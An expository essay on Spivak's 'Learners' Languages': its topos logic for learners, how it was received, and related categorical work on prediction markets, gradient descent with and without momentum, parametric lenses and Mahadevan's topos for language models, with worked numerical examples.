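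In the machine of p-trees, the invariants are exactly Spivak's logical propositions. The "henceforth" operator turns any set of trees into the largest proposition it contains, so "the first output is red" becomes "every output is red". Jacobs's temporal logic can express a temporary fact and then use this operator to make it permanent, whereas Spivak's logic can express only facts that stay true. This favours Jacobs's logic for specifying learners, since people often want to describe a starting point or a limited period of training.

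Jacobs left proof theory for later and named model checking, the automatic verification of such formulas, as an open research question. Others have since made progress on both. Dahlqvist and Schmid describe a sound and complete deduction system by Adámek for machines with polynomial interfaces. Its statements forbid particular trees, and under one of its two rules, forbidding a tree also forbids every tree that contains it. *COOL 2* (2023) presents an automated reasoner for a family of temporal and modal logics over coalgebras, with a probabilistic logic among its planned additions, and *Generic Model Checking for Modal Fixpoint Logics in COOL-MC* (2023) presents a model checker for logics of this kind. These tools require formulas in a fixed syntax, which an arbitrary set of infinite trees does not have. Dahlqvist and Schmid think a similar problem has held back specifications of this kind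 in general, because there are many ways to write them and no agreed one.

Spivak's list of future work starts with a richer language for building propositions about machines, beyond the logical symbols available in every topos. The second item is to understand these toposes' modalities, operators that modify a proposition as double negation does.

His third item concerns moving statements from one topos to another, which is needed to derive a property of a network from properties of its units. A proposition is by definition a part of the terminal object, and the usual maps between toposes preserve all finite limits, including the terminal object. The most natural maps between toposes of machines preserve only connected limits, which do not include the terminal object. For example, changing the interface of the machine of p-trees usually produces a machine other than the machine of trees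 for the new interface. A proposition about the old interface then becomes a formula about the machine produced, and Spivak leaves open how such statements carry over.

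## How was the paper received, and what was built on it?

Spivak's later papers build on the machines of *Learners' Languages* but make little use of their logic. Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson (2021) commented on the logic in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field that gives the paper one paragraph. They call the approach interesting and describe it as "opening up avenues to specification of what a learner is doing", but they give no example of such a specification.

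In *Learners and Poly*, Lieven Le Bruyn calls it surprising that learners form a topos. In *Learners' logic*, he works out the truth values and says "the aim of the game" is to distinguish efficient learners from inefficient ones, which he takes as a first hint that Grothendieck topologies will matter. Here, a Grothendieck topology is a rule about which sets of future paths are enough to settle a question about the present. Such sets are said to cover a tree, and a statement counts as true now if it holds at the end of every path in a covering set.

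Suppose, for example, that the paths containing at least one training pair cover every tree. The statement "the error stays below 0.1 from now on" then counts as true of a learner that will satisfy it after the next pair, whatever that pair is. But the axioms allow coverings to be chained, so it also counts as true of a learner that needs a million more pairs. This rule distinguishes learners that will eventually satisfy the statement, whatever pairs they receive, from learners that may not. To distinguish fast learners from slow ones, it would have to treat different trees differently. Le Bruyn doesn't propose a particular topology, and his post ends with "perhaps this will be continued".

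Spivak's own doubts were about applying the framework. In the slides for his September 2021 talk, he writes that he feels he has developed the machinery he wants, "But now I have to actually use it." He wants to know what makes things work, and lists coordination, cooperation, health and effectiveness. In the last part of the talk, "Where I'm stuck", he asks whether mathematics can describe a state of flow, or the "ping" of a well-hit golf ball, and whether both are a kind of efficiency. He also wonders whether his framework could show a fluid heated from below organising itself into rotating cells, which even out the temperature faster.

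Spivak also suggests that a system might want fairly predictable inputs while producing fairly unpredictable outputs, and asks, "Can we say that sort of thing?" The logic can't express this in the usual statistical sense of "predictable", because it has no probabilities. The larger difficulty is that Spivak had no definition of effectiveness. Once someone provides one, a proposition in the logic may be able to state it.

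### The officer and the organisation

Spivak posed these questions about Org, the structure that his later papers develop. Its objects are polynomial interfaces. An arrow from the interfaces p₁, …, pₖ to an interface p′ is a machine with the interface

[p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ pₖ, p′].

At each moment this machine outputs a map from the k inner interfaces, side by side, to the outer one. The map determines how the inner systems' outputs combine into one outer output, and how a response from outside reaches each inner system. The machine takes all the inner outputs and the outside response as input, then moves to a new state, which may connect the inner systems differently. A learner from A to B is the case with one inner interface, Ay^A, and the outer interface By^B. With no inner interfaces, the arrow is a machine with interface p′.

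Spivak compares such an arrow to the officer in charge of an organisation. The officer decides how employees pass information to each other and to the outside world, sees what they do and how the world responds, and changes the arrangement accordingly. The officer does not control what the employees do. A fixed circuit of logic gates also fits the definition, as an officer with only one state, who never changes anything. (Spivak's 2026 paper renames Org again, to PC.)

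In a small example from the slides, a gambler bets on an N-sided die by choosing N non-negative numbers that add up to N, and the number for the face that comes up multiplies the gambler's wealth. With two faces, the bet (0.6, 1.4) leaves 60% of the wealth after the first face and 140% after the second. An officer tells the gambler the result and keeps track of the gambler's wealth, which is the officer's state.

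### A prediction market

Shapiro and Spivak extend this idea to several forecasters. A forecaster's positions are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and its directions are the outcomes. The officer's state is a list of trust values, one for each forecaster, that add up to 1. The officer announces the average of the forecasts, weighted by trust, and then tells every forecaster the outcome. It updates the trust values by Bayes' rule, with the current values as the prior, multiplying each one by the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

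Suppose two forecasters each have trust 0.5 and gave the actual outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying trust by probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to new trust values of 0.8 and 0.2. With two possible outcomes, the same forecasts correspond to gamblers' bets of 1.6 and 0.4 on the actual outcome, so two gamblers who each start with 0.5 would end with 0.8 and 0.2. Shapiro and Spivak require every forecast to give every outcome a positive probability, because a single zero could otherwise permanently reduce a forecaster's trust to zero.

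The market is an instance of their main definition, a dynamic categorical structure. In a dynamic category, the arrows are states of machines, and they change in response to what flows through them. Updating a composite must give the same result as updating its parts and then composing them, so grouping forecasters in the market must not affect anyone's trust.

To check this, put the two forecasters into a group that has trust 0.6 in a larger market, and give the remaining 0.4 to an outsider who gave the outcome a probability of 0.25. The group's own forecast was 0.5. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so the group's trust rises to 0.75 and the outsider's falls to 0.25. Inside the group, trust moves to 0.8 and 0.2 as before. Multiplying the two levels gives 0.6 and 0.15, which are also the values in a single market without the group:

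| Forecaster | Trust before | Probability given to the outcome | Product | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group member | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Second group member | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Outsider | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Shapiro and Spivak prove that this works for any number of forecasters and any nesting. Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake, partly inspired the example, and they credit Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, with teaching them about it. *Learners' Languages* thanks David Dalrymple, who later led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. These acknowledgements don't show that anyone in AI safety has used the logic.

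### Passing back gradients

Their second example is gradient descent. The interface's positions are the real numbers, and the directions at each number are the tangent vectors there, which represent small changes to it. A unit therefore now receives a change to its output rather than a replacement for it.

In the two-unit network, the output is 6 and the target is 5, so the surroundings send back 5 − 6 = −1. The downstream unit changes its weight by 0.1 × 2 × (−1), from 3 to 2.8, and passes back 3 × (−1) = −3. The upstream unit changes its weight by 0.1 × 1 × (−3), from 2 to 1.7. The new weights are the same as before, but the number passed between the units is now the negative gradient.

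This version avoids what Hedges and colleagues called a hack. A unit also now receives an error signal from outside instead of a target, so outputs must be compared with targets outside the unit. Shapiro and Spivak prove that gradient descenders joined in series or in parallel form another gradient descender, whose parameters are the combined parameters of its parts.

The p-trees reappear in Shapiro and Spivak's paper, where they form a dynamic structure. Every other dynamic structure with the same interface has exactly one map into it. Shapiro and Spivak interpret such a map as a way for one system to run another, and they hope to prove that well-understood systems can run the systems of interest. But they state no propositions in the internal language in their definitions or two examples.

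### One diagram, two kinds of motion

In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak separates the description of a system from the rule that makes it move. The description, which he calls a smooth adaptive arrangement, has four parts:

- a space of parameters, with a rule for turning a gradient into a step;
- a map that carries outputs forward;
- a map that routes inputs back;
- a potential, which is a real-valued function such as an energy or a loss.

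These arrangements are the syntax, and Spivak gives two functors that turn them into machines in PC. Machines produced by the first functor store only the current parameters, while those produced by the second also store the parameters' momentum.

Consider a long chain of equal masses joined by equal springs, with one mass displaced by 1 and everything at rest. At each step, let the pull on a mass be 0.25 × (the sum of its neighbours' displacements minus twice its own). The first functor moves each mass by the pull. The second moves it by the pull plus whatever distance it moved in the previous step. The displaced mass then behaves as follows:

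| Step | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | −0.4375 |

Both columns have the same springs, masses and wiring, but the displacement spreads out like heat without momentum and travels as a wave with it.

The functor without momentum gives gradient descent. Spivak represents a neural network as an arrangement with zero potential, and the loss as a separate arrangement with no parameters, whose potential compares the prediction with the label. For the two-unit network, this again gives the weights 1.7 and 2.8. Because the construction is again a functor, Spivak describes backpropagation as the chain rule expressed as functoriality.

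Small changes to the description give other training methods. If the network's own potential is γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, instead of zero, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate. This is weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.95, and the example's new weights become 1.6 and 2.65. Replacing the fixed learning rate with the inverse of the potential's second derivative gives Newton's method, which reaches the minimum of (x − a)² + b in one step.

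The functor with momentum would be a poor way to train. Spivak proves that, for a closed system with a quadratic potential, each of its steps exactly preserves the symplectic pairing, which measures area in the space of positions and momenta. The steps therefore can't make every starting point converge to a minimum. For example, if a model wx is trained on a single pair with squared error, its weight will generally not settle at the best value.

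The paper's constructions are explicit enough that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could implement them from the definitions, with tests that reproduce the paper's four applications, including gradient descent and the wave equation. The paper does not list the internal language among its contributions or use it for gradient descent. It treats gradient descent as a machine, no longer as a condition on learners. This is more useful for building a learner but provides no way to describe one built by other means.

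### Why others preferred parametric lenses

Shiebler and colleagues base their account of learners on a different line of work, by Cruttwell and colleagues (2021). It starts from a reverse derivative category, in which every arrow f : A → B has a reverse derivative A × B → A that takes an input and a change in the output and returns a change in the input. An arrow and its reverse derivative form a lens, and the chain rule is the rule for composing these lenses. Applying the Para construction then gives parametric lenses, which serve as the learners.

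Shiebler and colleagues list several advantages of this approach in their survey. It rests on a categorical theory of differentiation, which the definition in *Backprop as Functor* did not. The request function, which they call "slightly more mysterious" in the original, follows from the composition of lenses. The approach also extends beyond real numbers. Wilson and Zanasi used reverse derivatives to train Boolean circuits, where ordinary gradients don't exist.

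Another advantage is that one can change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, without changing the network. This works because Cruttwell and colleagues treat an optimiser as a lens between parameter spaces. With momentum, for example, the stored state is a weight and a velocity. The forward part of the lens passes the weight to the network, and the backward part takes a gradient and returns a new weight and velocity.

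Spivak's maps between learners can't represent adding momentum, because they require the two learners to behave identically forever, and momentum changes how a learner behaves. Lenses between parameter spaces are closer to the maps he warned against using. Those looser maps are convenient for modifying a learner, but the topos theorem, and with it the logic for learners, depends on his stricter ones.

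The survey lists as an open problem that existing theories of derivatives assume changes have the same type as values. Polynomials do better here because their directions can differ from one position to the next, and Spivak uses this in his 2026 paper to handle curved spaces. The survey's other criticism, that category theorists have done little work on convergence, applies to both approaches. Their composition theorems cover only single updates and don't show whether repeated updates reach a minimum.

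In a 2024 position paper, Gavranović and colleagues extended the categorical approach from training to network design, presenting categorical deep learning as "an algebraic theory of all architectures".

### Another topos, for language models

Mahadevan's *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (2025) also proposes an internal logic for learning systems, but it uses a different topos and does not cite *Learners' Languages*. The objects of this topos are the functions that language models compute. An arrow from one function to another consists of a map between their inputs and a map between their outputs that are together compatible with both functions.

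This logic has three truth values. Given a model and a submodel, an input has value 1 if it belongs to the submodel, ½ if it doesn't but its output does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose a translation model has a submodel consisting of its English inputs and their French translations. A German sentence would have value ½ if the model gave it one of those French translations, and 0 otherwise. Mahadevan's truth values apply to a fixed function, whereas Spivak's describe when a statement about a learner becomes true during training. Mahadevan adds training separately, through the functor from *Backprop as Functor*.

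Mahadevan's argument that language models form a topos has a gap. He relies on the fact that functions between sets form a topos and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But a topos must also contain objects built from sets such as a single point or the set of inputs on which two models agree. These sets are generally not spaces of token sequences, so approximating functions doesn't supply the missing objects. The logic he describes therefore belongs to the topos of all functions between sets, in which the functions computed by language models are only some of the objects. He leaves a fuller account of the logic and all experiments to later papers.
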